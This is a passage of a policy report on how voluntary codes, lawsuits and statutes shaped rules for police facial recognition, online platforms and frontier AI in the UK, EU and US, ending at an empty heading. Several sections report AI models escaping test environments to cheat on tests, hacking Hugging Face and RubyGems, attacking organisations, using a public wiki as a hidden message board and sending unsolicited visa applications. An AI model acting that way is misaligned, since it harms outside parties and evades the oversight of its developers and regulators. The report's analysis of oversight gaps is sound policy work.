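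Secrecy limits what others can learn from a settlement. The Met agreed to pay Thompson in December 2024, but Big Brother Watch announced the payment only after the judgment in April 2026, without giving the amount. Other people whom LFR has misidentified so can't tell what their own claims might be worth, and insurers can't use the payment to price the risk. Character.AI's settlement has the same drawback. Detroit's settlement terms, however, are public, so a lawyer in another city can ask for the same limits on arrests.

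## Did interim measures bring binding rules nearer or put them off?

Lawmakers deciding whether to legislate often look at what opinions, promises and lawsuits have already achieved. A voluntary code can give them a text to copy or a reason to think they don't need a law. Political scientists and economists studied this choice in other fields, especially environmental policy, long before it arose for AI.

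### Two theories of voluntary action

Governments often rely on industry to help make policy in technically complex areas, because companies know more about them. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied self-regulation by European industry. The "shadow" in their title is the threat of legislation. On this theory, voluntary rules work when companies believe that the government will legislate if they don't restrain themselves.

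Even a credible threat to legislate can fail. In a paper for the London School of Economics, Niclas Meyer described an attempt at self-regulation in intermodal transport, which moves freight between ships, trains and lorries. The European Commission's threat to legislate seemed very credible, and public bodies had fairly strong control over the private process, but the threat did not have the predicted effect.

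Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argued that companies act voluntarily to make a law less likely. People who want a law have to spend time and money organising and lobbying for it, and if companies improve matters enough by themselves, the remaining gain may not be worth the expense. The article's evidence is that companies reduced their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation grew, as measured by membership of conservation groups. This fits both theories, since both predict that companies respond to a threat but differ over what happens to the law afterwards.

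A company might adopt voluntary measures to make a costly law less likely. Suppose the law would cost the company 100 and has a 60 per cent chance of passing, so the expected cost is 60. If voluntary measures cost 20 and cut that chance to 30 per cent, the company's total expected cost falls to 20 + (0.3 × 100), or 50. The company would save money as long as the measures cost less than 30.

Voluntary measures give the public some protection immediately, but they halve its chance of getting the law's full protection, from 60 to 30 per cent. If the law is worth *B* to the public, the measures are worth *v*, and the law would replace the measures, the public can expect 0.6*B* without the measures and 0.3*B* + 0.7*v* with them. It therefore gains only if the measures are worth more than three-sevenths, or about 43 per cent, as much as the law. That threshold could be a little lower if the law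 would take years to arrive or if campaigning for it would be expensive.

In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) modelled this contest over time and found a similar trade-off, in which the possibility of self-regulation saved administrative costs but also led to delays.

A company can also gain by making a law cheaper to comply with. Suppose that in the same example the voluntary measures give lawmakers a text to copy, which raises the chance of a law to 80 per cent but makes that law weaker. Because the company already does most of what the law requires, complying costs only another 30. Its expected cost is 20 + (0.8 × 30), or 44, less than it would pay if it tried to prevent the law.

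### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

If voluntary measures head off legislation, they should reduce people's support for it. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* with experiments on how three groups that press for environmental rules (voters, activists and government officials) responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Audubon, an American bird conservation group, helped with the study of activists.

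Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. Malhotra explained in a 2019 article for Stanford Graduate School of Business that companies may be trying to signal that they are solving the problem themselves and that costly regulation is unnecessary.

The result for officials is the most worrying because they help write the rules. But the experiments measured people's reactions to programmes, not whether a legislature passed a law. In practice, lawmakers also hear from critics and may later learn that a programme has failed. A company's announcement can even increase support for a law by drawing attention to the problem and showing that a solution is practical.

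AI companies have rarely met the condition that produced the strongest effect in the experiments. Twitter left the EU's disinformation code, Mistral did not publish the safety framework it had promised in Seoul, and Meta refused to sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI. If the experimental results apply to AI at all, these gaps should have made the industry's promises less persuasive.

### How ministers came round to a facial recognition law

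For much of the interim period for live facial recognition (LFR), ministers held that existing law was enough. In 2022, when a House of Lords committee asked for legislation on new police technologies, the government replied that a comprehensive network of checks and balances already existed. The *Bridges* case helped ministers defend this position. Although South Wales Police lost, the Court of Appeal accepted that the police had a legal basis for using LFR, and the Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025) still cites the judgment for that point.

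As policing minister, Diana Johnson later met the police, regulators, researchers, campaigners and industry. According to the Home Office, they broadly agreed that facial recognition would benefit from a specific legal framework and simpler oversight. Her successor, Sarah Jones, opened the consultation in December 2025. In the Home Office's *Consultation on a New Legal Framework* (2025), Jones still maintained that the police could already use the technology lawfully, but wrote that using it "at significantly greater scale" required a more specific law.

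According to the consultation, someone living in Croydon who wanted to understand the legal basis for the cameras on their high street would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document, and the force's own policy, legal documents and impact assessments. The Home Office thought this complexity reduced public confidence and made the police reluctant to expand their use of facial recognition. Its options assessment warned that, if the government did nothing, the police might not make the best use of the available technology.

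Ministers therefore wanted a law partly so that the police could use more facial recognition. Neither theory fits this motive well, because both assume that those regulated by a law would prefer to avoid it. By 2025 the police had much to gain from a clear statute, which would make their deployments harder to challenge in court.

Lawsuits may also have brought the statute nearer. The Home Office said it had faced judicial reviews and received large numbers of letters from the public, campaigners and MPs asking for changes to the law. *Bridges* had given ministers a reason to manage without a law for several years, but further challenges may have made that position harder to defend. The Met's victory over Thompson and Carlo can't have influenced the decision to consult, because it came two months after the consultation closed.

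### What the proposed law would do

The Home Office announced its plans on 4 November 2026. They have five main parts:

- **A watchdog** would advise on standards and scrutinise police use of current and future technologies. In extreme cases it could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using them.
- **Bias testing** would be compulsory. Independent testers would check police technologies for discrimination by age, gender or race.
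- **A rule on deployment** would require police use of facial recognition to be proportionate and based on intelligence. Officers could use it only where they believed that wanted people could be present.
- **A statutory code for the police** would set standards that every force had to follow.
- **A separate statutory code for business** would cover shops and other companies that use facial recognition against crime.

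The government first proposed a framework only for law enforcement, but in its response to the consultation it extended the framework to other public bodies and promised measures to keep police and private use consistent. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, whose own binding code covers policing, had advised against applying such codes to retailers. The change matters to shoppers because a store's system can misidentify them as easily as a police camera can.

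The government left some hard questions open. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the plans but asked which safeguards would be in the act itself and which in the code. Parliament can usually debate and amend an act in detail, whereas ministers can revise a code more easily. He also asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether a technology was acceptable, and how anyone would enforce the rules against businesses.

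Webster was also unsure whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. In 2025 the Home Office had considered options ranging from merging his office with the Forensic Science Regulator's to creating a larger body. The larger body might resemble the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which oversees covert surveillance, and approve some police uses independently. The Home Office had also not decided whether the law should take account of how serious an offence was, or how to define "serious".

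The ICO (2026) was concerned that two regulators might interpret the same practice differently. It wanted the law to require them to consult each other, with written agreements on how they would work together. Without these, the new law could replace one confusing set of rules with another.

The proposed rule on deployment looks fairly weak. The College of Policing already expects each deployment to be based on intelligence, and the Met's policy ties watchlists to the purpose of a deployment. On a busy London street, officers could nearly always believe that somebody on a long watchlist might be present. Unless the act or the code adds stricter limits, Parliament will largely have put existing police practice into law, as critics of waiting predicted. MPs could still tighten the rule when they debate the Police Reform Bill.

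The expansion of LFR went ahead in the meantime. The Home Office said the announcement followed an £11 million investment to triple the number of LFR vans available to police in England and Wales. Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch had argued that if the government took its consultation seriously, it would halt police use until the consultation had finished, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. The same article reported that the biometrics part of Webster's independent oversight post had been vacant for almost a year before he was appointed, and the surveillance camera part for longer.

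Liberty welcomed the promise of a legal framework in the King's Speech, the government's annual list of planned laws, but said safeguards should have been in place before facial recognition cameras reached town centres. Ministers have paid for the equipment and praised its results, so they now have a reason to favour a law that lets the police keep using it, although the law may still restrict the camera vans that forces have already bought.

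### How platforms' codes became benchmarks

The EU's rules for platforms give more support to the idea that voluntary codes can lead to law. The Commission criticised the first disinformation code in September 2020 and proposed the Digital Services Act three months later. It had other reasons for the proposal, which also covered illegal goods and advertising, but it also had two years of evidence from the code that promises alone were not enough.

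Platforms then negotiated the stronger code of 2022 while legislators were completing the act. Companies had accepted loose wording in 2018, when legislation was a distant prospect, and accepted detailed reporting once it was close, as the threat theory predicts. In 2025 the 2022 code and a revised hate speech code became benchmarks under the act.

The companies still had some control over how demanding the disinformation benchmark would be, and they cut their commitments by almost a third before it took effect. They resembled the company in the invented example that would accept a law if complying with it cost little. The Commission probably saved time by building on a finished text, but the companies could decide how much of that text to accept.

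Germany legislated much faster after testing a voluntary agreement. In December 2015 Facebook, Google and Twitter promised the German government that they would review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. In early 2017 jugendschutz.net, a youth protection body, reported posts as an ordinary user would. YouTube removed 90 per cent of the illegal posts, Facebook 39 per cent and Twitter 1 per cent. The justice minister, Heiko Maas, used these results to argue for a law, which parliament passed that June.

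This sequence took only 18 months, perhaps because the agreement included a promise that outsiders could easily test. Lawmakers could see which companies had failed and by how much. Britain's interim codes on terrorism and child sexual abuse produced no such figures for Parliament. They also can't have caused the decision to legislate, because the government announced its plans in April 2019, before it published the codes.

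### From safety frameworks to statutes

California first tried to regulate frontier models with a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Several developers opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering how people used them. The veto is therefore weak evidence that companies' promises had made a law seem unnecessary.

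A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, how they reduce the risks, how they protect their model weights and who within each company is responsible. The frameworks that companies had published since 2023 already covered most of these topics. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, and pointed out that it and other developers already did much of what the bill required.

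SB 53 also goes further than the frameworks did by requiring developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and barring them from retaliating against employees who warn of a catastrophic risk. But each developer still sets its own thresholds, and it can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on changes that removed this prohibition and brought the text close to California's SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027.

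The EU, by contrast, passed a law first. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks that could affect the whole EU market or society at large. Independent experts then drafted a code of practice, published in July 2025, that developers can follow to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter borrows the company framework with risk thresholds, but names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation.

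The table compares the three texts.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework? | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Developers that sign the safety chapter |
| Who sets the risk thresholds? | The developer | The developer | The developer, for risks that include the four named ones |
| How soon must they report a serious incident? | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
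| Must they stop if the risk is unacceptable? | No general duty | No general duty | Yes |

Several companies promised to stop work on any model they could not make safe, and later loosened that promise. California and New York made publishing a framework compulsory but did not impose a general duty to stop. The EU code includes such a duty, but a developer can decline to sign the code and try to show compliance another way.

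Karnofsky's hope that promises would become a first draft of the law has therefore largely come true, within about the "two or so years" he had suggested. The American laws only partly meet his stricter standard, that the law should require more of developers than they require of themselves. They add duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but on the most demanding promise they require less than several companies had once offered.

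The invented example, with its less demanding law, describes these laws better than either theory does. The frameworks did not stop California or New York from legislating, and probably made it easier, but they also gave both governors a milder alternative to the bills that developers had opposed.

### The EU's postponement

Governments can also put off a binding rule that they have already passed. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and policing, were due to begin in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties were due to begin.

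The delay also affects facial recognition. The AI Act's ban on real-time identification by the police has applied since February 2025, but the systems its exceptions allow count as high-risk. The duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight for these systems will therefore start 16 months late.

There is little sign that voluntary pledges caused the delay. More than 100 companies had signed the AI Pact, pledging to prepare for the AI Act early, but the Commission did not argue that these pledges made the Act's duties unnecessary. Its main reason was that standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to comply. Companies had also lobbied openly for a delay.

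The duties on general-purpose models kept their original timetable. One possible reason is that their developers already had a code to follow, which drew on the companies' own frameworks. Makers of high-risk systems had no comparable text. If this explanation is right, early voluntary work helped a binding rule take effect on time. But the rules on general-purpose models also apply to far fewer companies, which made them easier to prepare for and meant the Commission faced less resistance.

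### What three fields can prove

Nobody can observe when Parliament would have legislated on LFR without the College of Policing's guidance, or whether California would have passed a stricter law if no company had published a framework. The seven years between the first disinformation code and the 2025 benchmark could mean either that the code delayed the law or that the EU needed that long to learn what to require.

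The three fields are not independent tests either, because the EU used co-regulation for platforms and then for general-purpose models, and New York borrowed from California. They also differ in ways that matter as much to the timing of binding rules as any voluntary measure. Police forces wanted a clearer legal basis, while platforms and AI developers mostly wanted lighter duties. Governments had also been legislating about online content for years before they turned to frontier models.

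A better test would compare many industries or countries that faced similar threats of legislation, some with voluntary codes and some without. Researchers would need to record how likely a law seemed before each code appeared, because companies tend to volunteer when they already expect to be regulated. Otherwise, a code that companies adopted because a law was coming would look like a cause of that law.

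The evidence is firmer on what the laws contain, because anyone can compare a statute with the earlier promises. In all three fields, lawmakers relied heavily on existing practice. They readily made reporting, testing and written policies compulsory, but were more reluctant to require anyone to stop what they were doing. Companies and police forces were already writing reports and policies, so they could not easily object that requiring these was impossible.

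## What changed when rules became binding

Companies that already wrote reports gave up little when the law began to require them. A binding rule should change more at companies that had promised nothing, or less than the rule requires. Britain's Online Safety Act is a good case for checking this, because Ofcom could enforce the Act's duties on illegal content as soon as they began in March 2025.

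A platform that follows Ofcom's codes counts as complying with those duties, but it may use its own measures instead. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, it must then record those measures and explain how they meet the duties. That is usually more work than following the codes, so Ofcom's exact wording matters a lot.

### File-sharing sites and intimate images

Some of Ofcom's first targets were small file-sharing services that people used to share images of child sexual abuse. By October 2025 two of them, 1Fichier and Gofile, had started checking uploads against databases of known images, and several others had blocked visitors from Britain instead. The government had already asked companies to keep such images off their services in a voluntary code in 2020. But most people had never heard of these sites, so their owners had little reputation to lose by ignoring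 the code.

Ofcom was slower to close the gap its first codes had left on intimate images shared without consent. It proposed the same kind of check for them in June 2025 but planned to decide in autumn 2026, with a larger package of measures. In February 2026 the Prime Minister promised quick action on this abuse, and Ofcom brought its decision forward to May. The measure covers services with a medium or high risk of the abuse, including some small file-storage sites. About 50 organisations and people commented on it, and some warned that the databases may contain images nobody has checked, which could lead platforms to block lawful pictures.

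Ofcom took 11 months to get from a proposal to a decision, although platforms had long used the same technique against child abuse images. A regulator can amend a code faster than Parliament can amend an act, but still not very fast.

### Age checks

In 2017 Parliament voted to make porn sites check visitors' ages, but the government never brought that law into force and abandoned it in 2019. Most sites kept asking visitors to click a button saying they were 18. Since 25 July 2025, when the Online Safety Act's duties to protect children took effect, that has not been enough. Services that allow pornography must now use a "highly effective" check, such as estimating a visitor's age from a selfie or matching their face to an identity document.

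The ten most popular porn sites in Britain introduced such checks, and Ofcom reported that visits to porn sites fell by almost a third over the next three months. Years of voluntary action had produced nothing similar. Some visitors avoided the checks with a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a person in Britain appear to be in another country. Ofcom counted about 650,000 daily users of VPN apps before the deadline, more than 1.4 million in mid-August and about 900,000 in November.

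Some of the fall in visits was probably not real, because visits through a VPN aren't counted as British. Pornhub's owner said its own British traffic had fallen by 77 per cent, and complained that people were moving to sites that ignored the law. These figures don't separate children from adults, and an adult who won't upload a passport has as much reason to use a VPN as a 13-year-old. The figures are good evidence that the large sites changed what they did, but they don't measure how many children the checks protected.

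Six days after the deadline, Ofcom opened investigations into four companies that ran 34 porn sites between them. It fined one of them, AVS Group, £1 million in December 2025. Two months earlier it had fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for not answering its requests for information. 4chan refused to pay and was already suing Ofcom in an American court. Ofcom has the same difficulty with 4chan that the ICO has with Clearview, since neither company has much business in Britain to lose. But Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

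### Platforms under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. The European Commission opened its first formal case against X that December, and fined the company €120 million two years later. The Commission found that X's blue tick misled users about which accounts it had verified, that its library of advertisements was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers who wanted public data.

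The last two findings concern subjects that the disinformation code also covers. X had escaped its promises on them by leaving the code in May 2023, but the act still applied to it. This is the clearest example in the EU of a binding rule covering conduct that a voluntary one could not. Other platforms may have learned from the case well before the fine. As Christoph argued in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), companies that might have treated the act as a formality took it more seriously once the Commission started asking questions and publishing preliminary findings.

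There is much less evidence that the disinformation code itself works better now that it has legal backing. In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok published their first reports since the change, covering July to December 2025. According to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), the reports include chapters on the war in Ukraine and on elections, and data on how the platforms carried out their measures. The companies still write the reports themselves, and they had dropped many of their commitments before the change.

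The new arrangement adds an independent audit every year. Auditors can determine whether a company did what it said, which Mündges and Park could not do from the earlier reports. But the first full year under the arrangement ended only in June 2026, and confirming that a company kept a commitment does not establish that less disinformation is spreading. The hate speech code does have an outside test, but the first round after the code gained legal backing showed no clear improvement.

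### The EU code for general-purpose AI

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models has three chapters:

- **Transparency:** the developer fills in a standard form describing each model, including how it was trained and how much energy that took. Regulators and companies that build on the model can ask for the information.
- **Copyright:** the developer adopts a copyright policy, respects website owners' machine-readable refusals when it collects data, and gives copyright owners somewhere to complain.
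- **Safety and security:** the developer of a model with systemic risk writes a safety framework, assesses the risks, protects the model from theft and reports serious incidents.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral signed all three chapters of the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta signed none, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act. All of them must obey the act whether or not they signed. Christoph notes that signatories can expect more trust from the Commission, and companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, so the code gives a developer less protection than Ofcom's codes give a platform.

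Mistral never published the safety framework it voluntarily promised in Seoul, but it has now signed the code, which requires one for any model with systemic risk. Signatories must send the framework to the AI Office, but they need to publish only a summary, and only if that would help control the risks. Outsiders could therefore learn less from a compulsory framework than from the voluntary ones that companies have published online.

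### A year of duties without penalties

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models had to notify the Commission of these models and reduce systemic risks for a year before the AI Office could enforce those duties. During that year, the AI Office relied on "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discussed developers' practices with the developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these dialogues the "first tool of choice", even though the Commission now has stronger ones. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, found the supervision very cooperative (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

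Some developers cooperated less. In March 2026 an EU official said that a few smaller companies had been forthcoming but larger ones hesitated to share information, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (2026). The missing information included the training-data summaries that the act requires companies to publish. In August many developers had still published only sketchy summaries or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

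Some missing summaries were legal, because developers generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But the later deadline did not excuse OpenAI from reporting an incident in May 2026, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report that the act required, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). OpenAI had signed the code, and the duty to report had applied for nine months, but in May the Commission could not have fined it for failing to report.

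### The first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to require documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

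If a developer under scrutiny offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can also make that offer binding and close the matter. None of the voluntary commitments that AI developers loosened in 2026 were binding in this way.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Accounts of the requests differ, partly because they covered two subjects. According to Euractiv, more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the AI Office had already been in close contact with some of the other developers. The safety questions covered how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model after release.

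Events over the summer had made those questions more urgent. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the models did this to cheat on the test. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September Google reported a similar incident involving three companies.

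Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The AI Office had first read OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures about the incidents and found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Outsiders could not make a company answer such questions while its commitments were voluntary.

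The EU can get answers from developers more easily than it can check them. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three non-profits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare about themselves, because the most demanding duties depend on those declarations. That capacity is small, as Stan puts the evaluation unit's staff at 36, barely more than one for each company that received a request. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people across the office work on AI safety. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the AI Office and national authorities.

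Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers the summer's incidents. It regulates products, exempts research, and ties many of its duties to "placing on the market", but the incidents happened during tests. The Commission replies that the duties on systemic risk apply throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". If the Commission is wrong, the EU's strictest rules on AI would not apply during such tests.

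In September a Commission spokesman described the act as "fully enforced" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic and might begin that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

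### Two bans

Most of these rules require companies to assess, report and reduce risks, but the AI Act also bans some uses of AI. Since 2 February 2025, it has generally prohibited police from using real-time facial recognition in public places. Police may still use it to look for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to act against an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder or rape, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

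Even then, the police may use the technology only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. They also need a national law that allows the use and approval from a court or an independent authority, in advance unless the case is urgent. The Metropolitan Police could not continue its present deployments under these rules. Its watchlists contain thousands of people, its own officers approve each deployment, and some of its arrests in Croydon were for breaches of court-imposed conditions.

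The ban had an early test in Hungary, where parliament in March 2025 allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify people at prohibited gatherings, a category that soon included Budapest's Pride march. Civil liberties groups argued that this broke the AI Act, but that depended partly on whether the system worked in real time or searched recorded images later. The Commission says enforcement of the act's bans starts in August 2026, 18 months after this one began to apply. National authorities, rather than the AI Office, will generally supervise police compliance, and each country decides how far those authorities can fine public bodies.

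The ban on "nudification" took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Around the start of that year, users of X had discovered that xAI's chatbot Grok would undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. X first restricted the image tool to paying subscribers and then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Ofcom and the European Commission both opened investigations in January under existing platform laws.

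The ban applied within a year of the scandal, which is unusually fast for EU law. Lawmakers managed this by adding it to the Digital Omnibus, the same amendment that postponed the duties on high-risk systems. As with the rules on general-purpose models, it helped that lawmakers happened to be considering a suitable bill already.

X had changed Grok long before the ban, under pressure from the public and regulators, so the ban should matter more for apps whose whole business is digitally undressing people. General rules reached these apps only indirectly. In November 2025, for example, Ofcom fined the company behind one nudification site £50,000 for failing to check visitors' ages, not for the images its software made. The new ban covers the images themselves. The AI Office will enforce it against chatbots such as Grok, whose maker also built the underlying model, and national authorities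 will enforce it against most of the independent apps. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* warns that national enforcement depends on member states giving those authorities enough resources.

### From duty to penalty

Even after a regulator can enforce a rule, a further delay often follows before anyone pays for breaking it.

| Rule | Duty began | Regulator could enforce it | First fine |
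|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, largest platforms | August 2023 | August 2023 | December 2025 |
| Online Safety Act, illegal content | March 2025 | March 2025 | October 2025, for ignoring requests for information |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025 | August 2026 | None by 6 December 2026 |
| AI Act, police facial recognition | February 2025 | August 2026 | Depends on national law |
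| AI Act, nudification | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Too early |

Britain and the EU both gave companies time to prepare, but in different ways. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act 17 months before the duties on illegal content began, and Ofcom could enforce those duties as soon as they took effect. The EU's duties on general-purpose models began a year before its regulator could punish anyone for breaking them. The EU's approach obliges careful companies to comply sooner and gives the regulator time to learn from them. But some of the largest developers also learned that they could neglect a legal duty for months without penalty, much as they had learned from voluntary commitments.

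The Commission took two years to fine X after opening its case, even though it had its full powers throughout. If it opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic this winter and they take as long, it will decide them around the end of 2028, when both companies will probably have replaced the models that escaped.

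## How far the lessons carry to frontier models

Police facial recognition and social media changed slowly enough for lawmakers to catch up. The Metropolitan Police still follows much the same steps to scan crowds as it did in 2016, so a code that ministers write in 2027 will still fit what officers do. Frontier models change much faster and differ in other ways that could make these earlier cases a poor guide to governing them.

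### What is different about frontier models

Developers replace their models within months. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies in four years. The Court of Appeal's 2020 judgment still guides police forces, but a safety test from 2024 describes a model that few people still use. Rules will therefore last longer if they set out what developers must do with each new model, such as testing it and protecting its weights, than if they describe current models.

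Few companies can build frontier models. Six of them signed an accord at the White House in September 2026. A regulator can supervise six companies more closely than it can supervise every police force or file-sharing site. But a small group can also agree on a joint promise more easily, and Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found that voluntary programmes weakened support for strict rules most when every company in an industry had joined.

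Developers also use models internally before releasing them, for instance to help build the next one. The interim period for a frontier model can therefore begin before anyone outside the company knows the model exists, whereas people in Croydon could see the facial recognition cameras. A law that applies only from the day of release would not cover this early use, and several of the incidents in 2026 involved models that companies were still testing.

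Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model and try to remove its safeguards. A chief constable can switch off a camera and a platform can delete a post, but an order to recall a published model would not remove the copies on other people's computers, so a rule for such a model has to take effect before publication.

Regulators may also depend on the company to tell them when something goes wrong. Outsiders could test platforms by reporting hate speech and counting what the platforms removed, but when an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, gets into someone else's computer system, its developer often has the only full record. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a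 company's blog post, the Chinese news site Yicai reported (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

In September, OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents had been using an Austrian wiki as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that it had received an incident report from the company, but the Commission's spokesman would not say when. Cornelißen considers the date important because the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about this one for weeks. Outsiders can sometimes discover an incident themselves, but the public may still learn of it late. Researchers published an account of the agents' attack on RubyGems in September, four months after it took place.

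### What governs frontier models in the United States

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, and the state laws in California and New York mostly require developers to publish and follow their own frameworks. The federal government has relied on an executive order, private arrangements and a pledge.

The June 2026 order set up a 30-day review in which developers could give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of hacking. Developers could decline, and the government gained no authority to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

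By July, officials seemed to be using a similar power anyway. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story, cited two people who said that the administration was deciding which companies could use the latest models. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

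The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system and pointed out that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

This arrangement may restrain developers more than a published voluntary code would, because they have good reason to keep the goodwill of the officials who control access. But outsiders cannot check whether those officials treat companies alike. The Court of Appeal found a similar fault in South Wales Police's rules on live facial recognition, which left too much to the discretion of individual officers.

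The pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.) President Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The accord refers only vaguely to future laws.

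The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with a White House task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027**, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

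The companies did not set a date for the auditors to finish their work, and the promises remain voluntary.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

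A week earlier, the task force had told AI companies that they must report and fix security incidents. Anthropic had just disclosed that one of its test models had sent the State Department 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and the rest in August. Officials had not processed any of them. The task force called reporting a national security obligation but did not specify a penalty for failing to report, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

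### Bills in Congress

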